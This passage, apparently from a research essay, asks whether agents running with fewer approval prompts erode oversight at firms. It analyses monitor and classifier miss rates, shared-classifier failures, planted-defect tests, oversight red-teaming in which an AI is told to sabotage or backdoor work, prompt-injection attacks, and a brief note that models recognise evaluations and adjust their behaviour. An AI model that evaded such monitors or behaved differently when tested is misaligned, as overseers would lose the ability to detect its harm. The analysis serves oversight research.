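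But their central worry doesn't depend on that claim. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's labour. If AI does the work, governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, and rich companies can use their money to shape the laws that might have restrained them. A firm could stop every action it regards as harmful and still contribute to this loss of influence. High effective oversight inside firms would therefore weaken the erosion hypothesis without disproving gradual disempowerment.

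*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped while people were still better than AI at difficult checks, firms in high-risk markets would have a commercial reason to keep paying people to do them. AI has kept improving quickly since the paper appeared, so the assumption has held so far.

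### The case for containment

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting those applications in organisations. They argue that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators take time to change. In the meantime, firms can develop controls that do not require a person to approve each action, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limiting each system to the permissions it needs.

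They also dispute the idea that competition always punishes caution. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, reports their point that safety works very differently across sectors. In the self-driving sector, for example, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The between-firm part was positive in this case, because work moved away from a firm with a poor safety record. But the injury was easy to trace to Cruise's car, and a company whose agent quietly corrupts a few customer records may never face the same penalty.

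The adoption lag also protects less than it seems to when employees can act alone. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but a doctor can describe a patient's symptoms to a chatbot on her phone today. In such cases, individual habits are relevant to the argument about society.

Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which doesn't bear on whether it is true. Thompson (2026) makes a more useful challenge in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, may justify extraordinary government action.

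Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows. They propose resilience, or spreading defences across society, for instance by helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful models, because a restriction fails everywhere once somebody gets round it.

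They also admit that resilience needs many public bodies to work together, that the United States government is bad at this, and that they have yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both sides support. The containment case therefore rests partly on a recommendation about what institutions could do, and they doubt that the most important institution is doing it.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 piece on coding agents, argues that there have been no mass layoffs in software, where few regulations protect jobs, and that most other professions should be safer still. This is evidence about employment, but engineers can keep their jobs while checking less. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, more people reviewed code, but they covered a smaller share of the changes.

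The two arguments depend on individual behaviour in different places:

| Argument | Step | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Firms that check less grow faster | Costs, liability and customers' demands |
| Erosion | The economy needs less human labour | What AI can do, and its price |
| Erosion | People fail to resist | Individuals, as voters and consumers |
| Containment | Risky sectors adopt AI slowly | Institutions, unless employees go round them |
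| Containment | Other controls replace approval | Firms, and the staff who respond to what the controls find |
| Containment | Society becomes more resilient | Legislatures, public agencies and their budgets |

A developer's approval setting affects these steps only indirectly, if at all. Even if every developer read every approval prompt, firms that found a cheaper way to work could still take business from the rest.

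### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the clearest legal duty to keep people able to oversee AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. The article generally doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

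The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation came into force six days earlier, on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. The rules for some other high-risk systems start in 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

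The European Union has therefore postponed the duty by at least 16 months. The delay came before the duty had constrained anyone, and it fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that regulation will lag behind AI. But ordinary coding agents aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't have stopped a developer from using full bypass even without the delay.

Three American states have taken a different approach and regulate the largest developers of the most advanced models.

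| Law | Main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

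New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. All three laws require developers to describe their safeguards and disclose serious failures, and Illinois will also require an outside check. None of them requires a person to approve what an agent does, so a developer could comply with all three while removing every permission prompt from its products.

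Financial regulators have also avoided requiring approval of every action. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls proportionate to an application's capabilities and potential harm, rather than mandatory human sign-off on each output. In Britain, four regulators said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the four, holds senior managers personally responsible for AI systems and will extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses.

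Human involvement in these places could therefore fall a lot with the regulators' agreement. Laws of this kind mainly affect effective oversight, by making failures more expensive for the firm that causes them. In the earlier example, a rule that made firms pay for all of the harm instead of a third would lower the break-even point from $10,000 to about $3,300.

### What firms tell their regulators

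Most surveys of how firms oversee AI are one-off surveys by vendors, but the Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed British financial firms four times. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the results for 2022 and 2024, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives those for 2026.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
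|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses supplied by third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |

Part of each rise may come from changes in which firms responded. The number of respondents grew from 118 in 2024 to 196 in 2026, and Legal 500 notes that the kinds of firm and the scope of the questions also changed. The detailed results for 2026 come from only 105 firms.

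The surveys don't show whether autonomy rose or fell between 2024 and 2026, because the 2024 figure counts AI uses and the 2026 figure counts firms. In 2024, 2% of AI uses made decisions fully autonomously. In 2026, 2% of firms (about two of 105) had agents with broad autonomy.

On their own, the 2026 answers support the institutional-containment reply. Eighty percent of firms had deployed agents, but mostly to recommend actions that people then decided on and carried out. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. These are the high-stakes decisions in which people should remain involved if the reply is right. But the firms were reporting to the authorities that supervise them, so they had an incentive to appear careful.

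Nearly all the surveyed firms (94%) had general AI policies, and many checked systems before using them, but significantly fewer kept monitoring them afterwards. For systems they had built, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems they had bought. For the most important bought systems, 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the supplier. If bought systems continue to replace ones built in-house, firms will understand less of what they run, even if no firm lowers its standards for either kind.

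The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 at which several participating firms wanted to rely less on individual approval and more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, because agents made it harder to keep a person in the loop. That change would be an improvement only if the monitoring exists, and monitoring after deployment was among the weaker controls in the 2026 survey.

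Other surveys give such different numbers that they must be measuring different things. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy. The Bank's 2% refers to broad autonomy, whereas the 93% might include firms whose agents sort emails without asking.

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders. In 41% of their organisations, agents could make or approve important business decisions, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. Only 6% could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. These organisations were more willing than the others to let agents make financial transactions without prior approval (54% against 33%). When an agent acted incorrectly, 77% of them stopped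 every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others.

The institutional-containment reply predicts this pattern of fewer approvals and better control in the same organisations. The real difference may be larger than 15 points, because an organisation that monitors badly will miss some of the errors it failed to stop. But EY sells advice on such controls, the survey can't show that the controls caused the difference, and very few organisations had them. The survey is also the first in its series, so it can't show whether the 6% is growing.

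### One classifier, many firms

An average across firms also doesn't show how often they fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each rely on a classifier that misses 11% of harmful commands, as auto mode's classifier did when Anthropic tested it with planted commands. If every firm has its own independent classifier, a new kind of attack gets past about 110 of them, and rarely many more or fewer. If all of them use the same classifier and it returns the same result everywhere, the average is still 110, but the attack gets past all 1,000 firms 11% of the time and none the rest of the time.

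Let *m* be the miss rate, *n* the number of firms and *ρ* the correlation between any two firms' misses, from 0 for independent classifiers to 1 for identical ones. The standard deviation, or typical spread, of the share of firms that an attack gets past is:

√(*m*(1 − *m*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*))

With 1,000 firms and a miss rate of 11%, the spread is 1 percentage point when the correlation *ρ* is 0, about 17 points when it is 0.3 and 31 points when it is 1. Adding more firms barely reduces the spread unless *ρ* is close to zero. With 10,000 firms and a *ρ* of 0.3, it is still about 17 points.

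The spread matters when a society can absorb scattered failures but not simultaneous ones. If a payment system can cope with trouble at 150 of its 1,000 banks, fewer than one in 10,000 attacks would exceed that limit with independent classifiers. If the banks shared a classifier that gave them all the same answer, about one in nine attacks would exceed it. Every bank could truthfully report an effective oversight of 0.89 in both cases, so adding up the reports would not reveal the greater risk from sharing a classifier.

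Real firms lie between the extremes. The same classifier may block a command at one firm and allow it at another because the user's instructions differ, and firms have different sandboxes and backups behind it. Sharing a classifier also helps because a vendor that learns of an attack at one customer can correct the classifier for all of them within days, while firms with separate classifiers would each have to discover the problem.

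A vendor's decisions can also outweigh many personal settings. Switching from auto mode to full bypass raises the miss rate for a developer's own harmful commands from 11% to 100%. If a million developers use auto mode and their agents attempt equal numbers of harmful commands, an update that raises the classifier's miss rate from 11% to 12% lets through as many additional harmful commands as about 11,000 of those developers switching to full bypass. An update that lowers the miss rate by one point prevents just as many, and neither change would appear in counts of users' settings.

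The same is true of oversight inside the companies that develop the models. If an agent at one of them weakened the training or testing of the next classifier, the flaw could affect every customer, including banks whose staff had never skipped a check. The American state laws therefore address a large share of the risk by regulating a handful of companies, whereas a rule about approval settings would have to cover millions of people.

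In British finance, the stakes are concentrated in a few firms. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of the high-impact systems in the Bank's 2026 survey. If that figure comes from the 105 full responses, a change at one of those ten affects about 15 times as many high-impact systems, on average, as a change at one of the others. The firms' AI suppliers are concentrated too, and most of the firms that use those suppliers' models can't inspect the models closely.

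Kapoor and Narayanan objected to restricting models on the grounds that a single chokepoint is brittle. A classifier used by most firms is also a single chokepoint, so by the same reasoning, the growing share of the largest providers is a problem for the two authors' case for containment.

*The Mills Review* (FCA) warns that as firms and consumers delegate more to AI, the danger shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England raised a related concern in November 2026. Agents at different institutions may respond to similar information, which could make market swings larger even if each agent does what its owner wants.

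The authorities have been slower to use their powers. A British regime lets the Bank and the FCA investigate outside companies that the financial system depends on, including AI and cloud providers. By January 2026, more than a year after the regime began, the authorities hadn't placed a single company under it, according to Investment International's *Treasury Select Committee warns financial system not prepared for major AI-related incident*. The financial firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

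## Indicators that could tell erosion from containment

An observation can help decide between the erosion hypothesis and the institutional-containment reply only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Bayes' rule shows how much it should change someone's mind:

odds of erosion afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observation under erosion ÷ its probability under containment)

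The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under erosion divided by its probability under containment. Multiplying the prior odds of erosion by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose someone thinks erosion and containment equally likely. A further rise in auto-approve might have a probability of 0.95 under erosion and 0.85 under containment, because people dislike prompts in either case. The ratio is then about 1.12, and the probability of erosion rises only from 50% to 53%. A large fall in the share of harmful actions caught by firms' layers of oversight might have a probability of 0.6 under erosion and 0.1 under containment. The ratio is then 6, and the probability of erosion rises from 50% to 86%. Someone who began at 20% would move to 22% after the first observation alone, or to 60% after the second alone.

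About 16 independent observations of the weaker kind would provide as much evidence as one of the stronger kind. Monthly reports of rising auto-approve are not independent, because a rise in March makes a rise in April likely under both predictions. A year of such reports adds little to the first one.

These probabilities are judgments, and people will disagree about them. A critic who prefers 0.4 and 0.2 for the stronger observation gets a ratio of 2 and a probability of 67%. Both sides should therefore write down their numbers before the data arrive, so that neither can falsely claim afterwards to have expected the result.

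### Ten indicators

Turn length can't distinguish erosion of oversight from containment. Anthropic's February study measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Ambitious tasks make turns longer, while faster models and agents that share the work make them shorter. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast and people were returning from holiday projects to their jobs, so the decline isn't evidence that oversight recovered.

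In the table, an asterisk marks indicators that can't discriminate because both predictions expect the same thing.

| Indicator | Erosion predicts | Containment predicts | Latest reading | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review coverage, by stakes | Falls even for high-stakes work | Falls only for low-stakes work | 62% to 79% of AI-assisted changes in open-source AI projects; not split by stakes | Firms, code-hosting sites |
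| Catch rate for planted defects | Falls | Holds or rises | For planted commands, 13.6% by people and 89% by a classifier; no figure for a firm's layers together | Firms, vendors, outside testers |
| Harmful actions that escape, per million agent actions | Rises | Holds or falls | No direct count | Firms; vendors see part |
| Layer that caught each incident | More often a customer or outsider, after the harm | Mostly an internal layer, before the harm | Individual cases only | Firms, some regulators |
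| Exceptions to managed settings | Multiply and become permanent | Stay few and expire | No published count | Administrators |
| Life of rules made after incidents | Short | Long | Too early to tell | Firms, auditors |
| Staff time for oversight against agent activity | Falls, and catch rates fall too | May fall, but catch rates hold | About 50 cases a week reach people from Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring | Firms |
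| Autonomy in high-risk uses | Spreads without tested controls | Stays rare or follows tested controls | Under 10% of surveyed British financial firms expect agents to make payments or execute trades | Firms, regulators |
| Share of sessions on auto-approve* | Rises | Rises | 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in full bypass | Vendors |
| Session length* | Rises | Rises | Longest turns over 45 minutes in January 2026 | Vendors |

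Review coverage needs to be split by stakes because the overall figure can rise while coverage of high-stakes changes falls. Suppose 5% of a firm's changes are high-stakes. If coverage of these falls from 100% to 60% while coverage of the rest rises from 70% to 75%, overall coverage rises from 71.5% to about 74%. The result can also depend on whether each change or each contributor counts equally. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

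Firms could also publish a permission list, which records what they let their AI systems do at each level of human approval, including none. This is the institutional counterpart of a user's approval setting. An auditor could compare two years' lists to see whether any high-stakes action had moved to "no approval". The list is one of 14 metrics that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes for companies that use AI to develop AI, and Chan and colleagues consider it one of the easiest to start with.

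A permission list shows what a firm allows on paper, so it helps to count the exceptions too. A bank might forbid full bypass yet exempt 40% of its developers. Each exception needs an end date in the record, because a one-week exemption for moving a database is very different from one that nobody reviews.

The lifespan of a rule made after an incident takes longer to measure. Suppose such a rule has a 5% chance each month of disappearing or falling into disuse under erosion, and a 1% chance under containment. After two years, about three of ten rules would survive under erosion and about eight under containment. After six months, the figures would be about seven and nine, so a rule still in force then is only weak evidence of containment. Researchers would have to list the rules when firms adopt them, since people forget the ones that lapse, and later check whether anyone still enforces the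 rules that remain.

### Blocks, escapes and the layer that worked

Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it oversees its own agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists oversight as one of three things the company will measure. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) names the components of oversight as coverage, latency and escalation rate, which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes as how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags behaviour.

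About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second monitor, which examines activity afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most urgent cases each week went to people. At a billion decisions a month, that is one case sent to a person for every 4.5 million decisions. This ratio doesn't count other human review of agents' work, such as code review.

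Full coverage and a delay of seconds show that the monitor is running, but they don't show how well it recognises harm. The block rate doesn't show this either. One block in 47,000 is about 21 per million. If every block is correct and the monitor catches a share *c* of harmful actions, then:

escapes per million = blocks per million × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

If Anthropic's internal monitor caught 89% of harmful actions, as auto mode's classifier did on plainly dangerous commands, fewer than 3 harmful actions would escape per million decisions. If it caught 19%, as the classifier did on ambiguous tasks devised by Ji and colleagues, about 91 would. At a billion decisions a month, that is roughly 2,600 or 91,000 escapes. Neither number is an estimate of real harm, because the monitor may do better or worse than that classifier and some of its blocks must be false alarms. But the same published block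 rate fits both outcomes, which differ by a factor of about 35. A falling block rate is just as ambiguous, because the agents may have improved or the monitor may have got worse.

Block rates also differ between vendors partly because their systems review different sets of actions. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, nearly 1,900 times Anthropic's internal rate. Cursor's allow-lists and sandbox already handle many commands, so its classifier mostly reviews the doubtful ones, whereas Anthropic's monitor reviews every action.

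Records of how each problem came to light would be more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record who or what reviewed each item, which defects it had, how serious they were and when they were found. If oversight is eroding, a growing share of serious defects should surface only after release. The number of incidents is a poorer guide, because a firm that improves its monitoring will find more of them. OpenAI could supply some of this information. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and disclosed six. If each report named which layer of oversight caught the behaviour and which layers missed it, outsiders could follow the pattern over time.

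Even a complete record can mislead, because each problem is counted only for the first layer that catches it. If a firm puts an AI reviewer in front of its human reviewers and the AI finds half of what they would have found, the humans will catch half as many problems even though they are as careful as before. Testing a layer on past failures helps with this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis in which automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Those bugs had got past every layer in use at the time, so the figure estimates what automated review adds to the other layers. It may be too high for future bugs if Anthropic improved the reviewer by studying the same incidents.

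### Planting defects on purpose

A firm can measure its catch rate without waiting for accidents by inserting known defects into ordinary work, recording which layer stops each one, and removing them before they reach a customer. Because the testers know how many defects they planted, they also know how many got through. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands compared two layers separately. A test of the erosion hypothesis would run defects through all of a firm's layers together, at several levels of stakes, and repeat this each year with defects of similar difficulty.

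With 100 planted defects a year, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45% would just exceed what chance could easily produce. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 750 planted defects a year. Small firms would have to pool their tests, and even a large firm could measure only big changes in its most sensitive work, where there are few places to plant defects.

Chan and colleagues propose a harsher version, called oversight red-teaming. The company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors, and measures the percentage of attempts its oversight catches. It does this in a sealed copy of its systems, which prevents real damage but makes the test less realistic. The test also can't measure how often an agent would attempt sabotage without being told to.

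The choice of defects largely determines the score. Auto mode's classifier missed 11% of one set of harmful actions and 81% of another, so a firm could improve its results by planting more obvious defects. Outsiders can prevent this by keeping some of the test secret. In the work Anthropic commissioned from it, Apollo Research kept a set of attacks hidden from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore carried over to attacks that Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier against.

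A test can also be too easy to show what a layer contributes. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models, hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in full bypass. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

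People may read more carefully when they know that some defects are deliberate. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. The extra care would be good for the firm, but its catch rate would then overstate the oversight at firms that run no such tests. AI reviewers may react too, as Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Testers therefore need defects that neither people nor models can tell from ordinary mistakes.

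### If automated oversight replaces people

In a third outcome, effective automated oversight would replace human review even in high-stakes work. Someone who considers only erosion and containment could mistake this loss of human review for erosion.

Suppose all three outcomes start out equally likely, and someone assigns these probabilities to two observations:

| | Erosion | Containment, with people still in high-stakes work | Effective automated replacement |
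|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that people review far fewer high-stakes changes | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability that the catch rate for planted defects rises | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the outcome after the first observation | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Probability of the outcome after both | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If erosion and containment were the only outcomes considered, the probability of erosion after the first observation would have been 86%. The calculation treats the two observations as independent given each outcome, which is only roughly right, because the same new product might cause both.

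A firm can test for replacement more directly by sending the same planted defects through its oversight layers with and without the human reviewers. If the reviewers catch little that the automated layers miss, even in ambiguous, high-stakes work, automated oversight has replaced human oversight. In Anthropic's tester experiment, people added only about half a percentage point to what the classifier caught, but the commands were obvious and the people were inattentive. A similar result from senior engineers reviewing payment software would be much stronger evidence.

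Another useful indicator is whether anyone still understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and development at short notice and question the people responsible for it. Those people have to explain, without help from AI, its design, its behaviour and how they produced it. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

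If one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, 22 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's, not counting setting up access. Frequent failures would suggest that automated oversight had replaced human understanding if the catch rate were high, and erosion if it were falling. No frontier developer has tried the method yet. A trial without failures would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the auditors ask poor questions.

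Testers can plant only the kinds of defect they have thought of. Automated oversight could therefore score well on planted defects for years and then miss a new kind of failure at every firm that uses the same product. Planting the same defects at many firms would at least show how often their oversight layers fail together.

### Following the same users and firms

The most direct test of the argument from users to institutions would follow firms for several years and check whether changes in users' settings come before changes in the firm's oversight. Let *M* be the share of a firm's sessions in full bypass and *R* its no-review rate:

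*R* next year = *f* + *k* + *b* × *M* this year + error

Each firm's constant, *f*, accounts for lasting differences such as a cautious culture, and each year's constant, *k*, accounts for changes that affect every firm equally, such as a better model. If *b* is 0.5, a rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's bypass share precedes a rise of 5 points in its no-review rate. Because the no-review rate measures only human involvement, the researchers would repeat the analysis with the catch rate for planted defects.

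A multilevel model that added individual developers within each firm could show whether developers start using bypass more after their colleagues do, which would be evidence of imitation, or whether the firm hired people who already preferred it.

Vendors seem to have much of the necessary data on users. Anthropic's study of agentic coding used about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which is too few to show how anyone changed. A panel could follow fewer people and include all their sessions. It would still miss some of the riskiest work, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions when customers build their own agents. Firms and the sites that host their code hold the review records, so somebody would have to match those records to the vendors' data without exposing either.

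The estimate of *b* assumes that no other change within a firm affects both its bypass share and its later oversight. A new security chief could break this assumption by banning bypass this year and requiring more review next year. The two would be correlated, and the change in oversight might be attributed to users when it came entirely from management. A serious incident could produce the same pattern.

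Statistical adjustment can also remove the effect that researchers are looking for. If bypass leads developers to produce more code than reviewers can keep up with, the volume of code is part of how users' habits weaken oversight, and adjusting for volume would hide that part. Agarwal and colleagues offer some help in deciding what to adjust for. From 3,100 articles and forum threads by practitioners, they built a theory of code review with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Its central claim is that AI's effect on review depends on a team's expertise and how it organises the work. The theory is a set of proposals to test, but to use it, researchers have to say which factors they regard as causes and which as consequences.

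The study would also need about 200 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between changes in bypass and later changes in oversight. The firms with the weakest oversight could easily be the ones that withdraw partway through, which would make oversight look better than it is.

### The change of default as a natural experiment

Anthropic changed the default for Team plans in August 2026 but for Enterprise plans only in a later version of the software, which allows a quicker comparison. Researchers can use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in one group with the change in the other.

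Suppose serious incidents per 1,000 sessions fell from 8 to 5 at firms on the Team plan and from 6 to 5 at Enterprise firms over the same weeks. The estimated effect of the new default is the difference between these changes, a reduction of 2 incidents per 1,000 sessions. If the share of sessions in auto mode rose by 50 percentage points more on Team than on Enterprise because of the default, the reduction would be 4 incidents per 1,000 sessions that switched.

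The same comparison could show how firms respond when prompts disappear. Researchers would check whether Team firms, compared with Enterprise firms, began to enforce the sandbox or reviewed a larger share of changes. If the institutional-containment reply is right, firms will strengthen other layers when the classifier alone isn't enough. If firms relaxed those layers too, and their catch rates fell, that would be evidence of erosion.

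All this assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- On August 7, a week before the change, Anthropic stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier's extra computing. Use of auto mode might have risen for that reason alone.
- Keen users had already switched while auto mode was optional. The new default mainly moved people who had never chosen a mode, and they may react differently from those who had.
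- Enterprise administrators could adopt auto mode early, so some of the comparison group had already changed.
- Firms partly choose when to install an update, and an update can change other things too. Anthropic's release notes for November 9, for example, also introduced a new default Fable model. Comparing groups by the date of release, not of installation, removes the first problem but not the second.

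The method of counting incidents must also stay the same. If it relies on what the classifier blocks, a session in auto mode will leave different traces from one with prompts, even if the agent does the same things. Reversed changes, restored backups and planted defects are safer outcomes to count.

Even a clear result may not reflect slower changes in policy, because the comparison ends once most Enterprise firms install the newer version, and a firm may need years to rewrite its review policy. The vendor also makes the decision to replace prompts with a classifier, so the experiment can show what happens when people lose their prompts in this way, but not whether developers who choose full bypass are an early sign of what their employers will do.

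### Firms that manage to the metric

Once managers have to report an indicator, they may improve the number without improving oversight. Suppose a firm reviews 70% of its changes and finds 60% of the defects in them, which catches 42% of all defects. Under pressure to report better coverage, it reviews 95% of changes, but so hastily that it finds only 40% of the defects in them. Its reported coverage has risen, but it now catches only 38% of all defects. Similarly, a firm could reduce its count of exceptions by loosening the general rule, or its count of incidents by defining "incident" more narrowly.

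Indicators are harder to manipulate when they are reported in pairs. A firm that reports both coverage and the catch rate for planted defects can't benefit from hasty approvals, provided somebody else plants the defects. The proposed comprehension audits come at short notice because surprise also makes manipulation harder. Bodkin and colleagues warn that people may not understand what they review even if figures for comments or reading time hold steady. They suggest using such figures to decide where auditors should look.

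### Who could see the data

Outsiders currently depend on what firms choose to release. Chan and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share several of the best indicators, because data on AI use in high-stakes decisions would reveal their strategy and defect records would reveal their weaknesses. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect firms' secrets, but outsiders couldn't use them to tell whether a particular firm had given up oversight.

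Independent evaluators inside a company could see more. Anthropic plans to embed several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff, and have them monitor its published measurements. Work by the evaluation group METR shows how this might work in practice. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR called its access unprecedented, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. A study of oversight would face similar limits on what it could publish, because a full account of which attacks got through would also help attackers.

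These arrangements cover companies that develop AI, but the erosion hypothesis is about firms in general. A bank or hospital that uses agents publishes nothing comparable. Its regulator or insurer could ask for the results of planted-defect tests, the number of exceptions to managed settings, and which layer of oversight caught each serious incident. The firm could provide all of these without handing over code or conversations.
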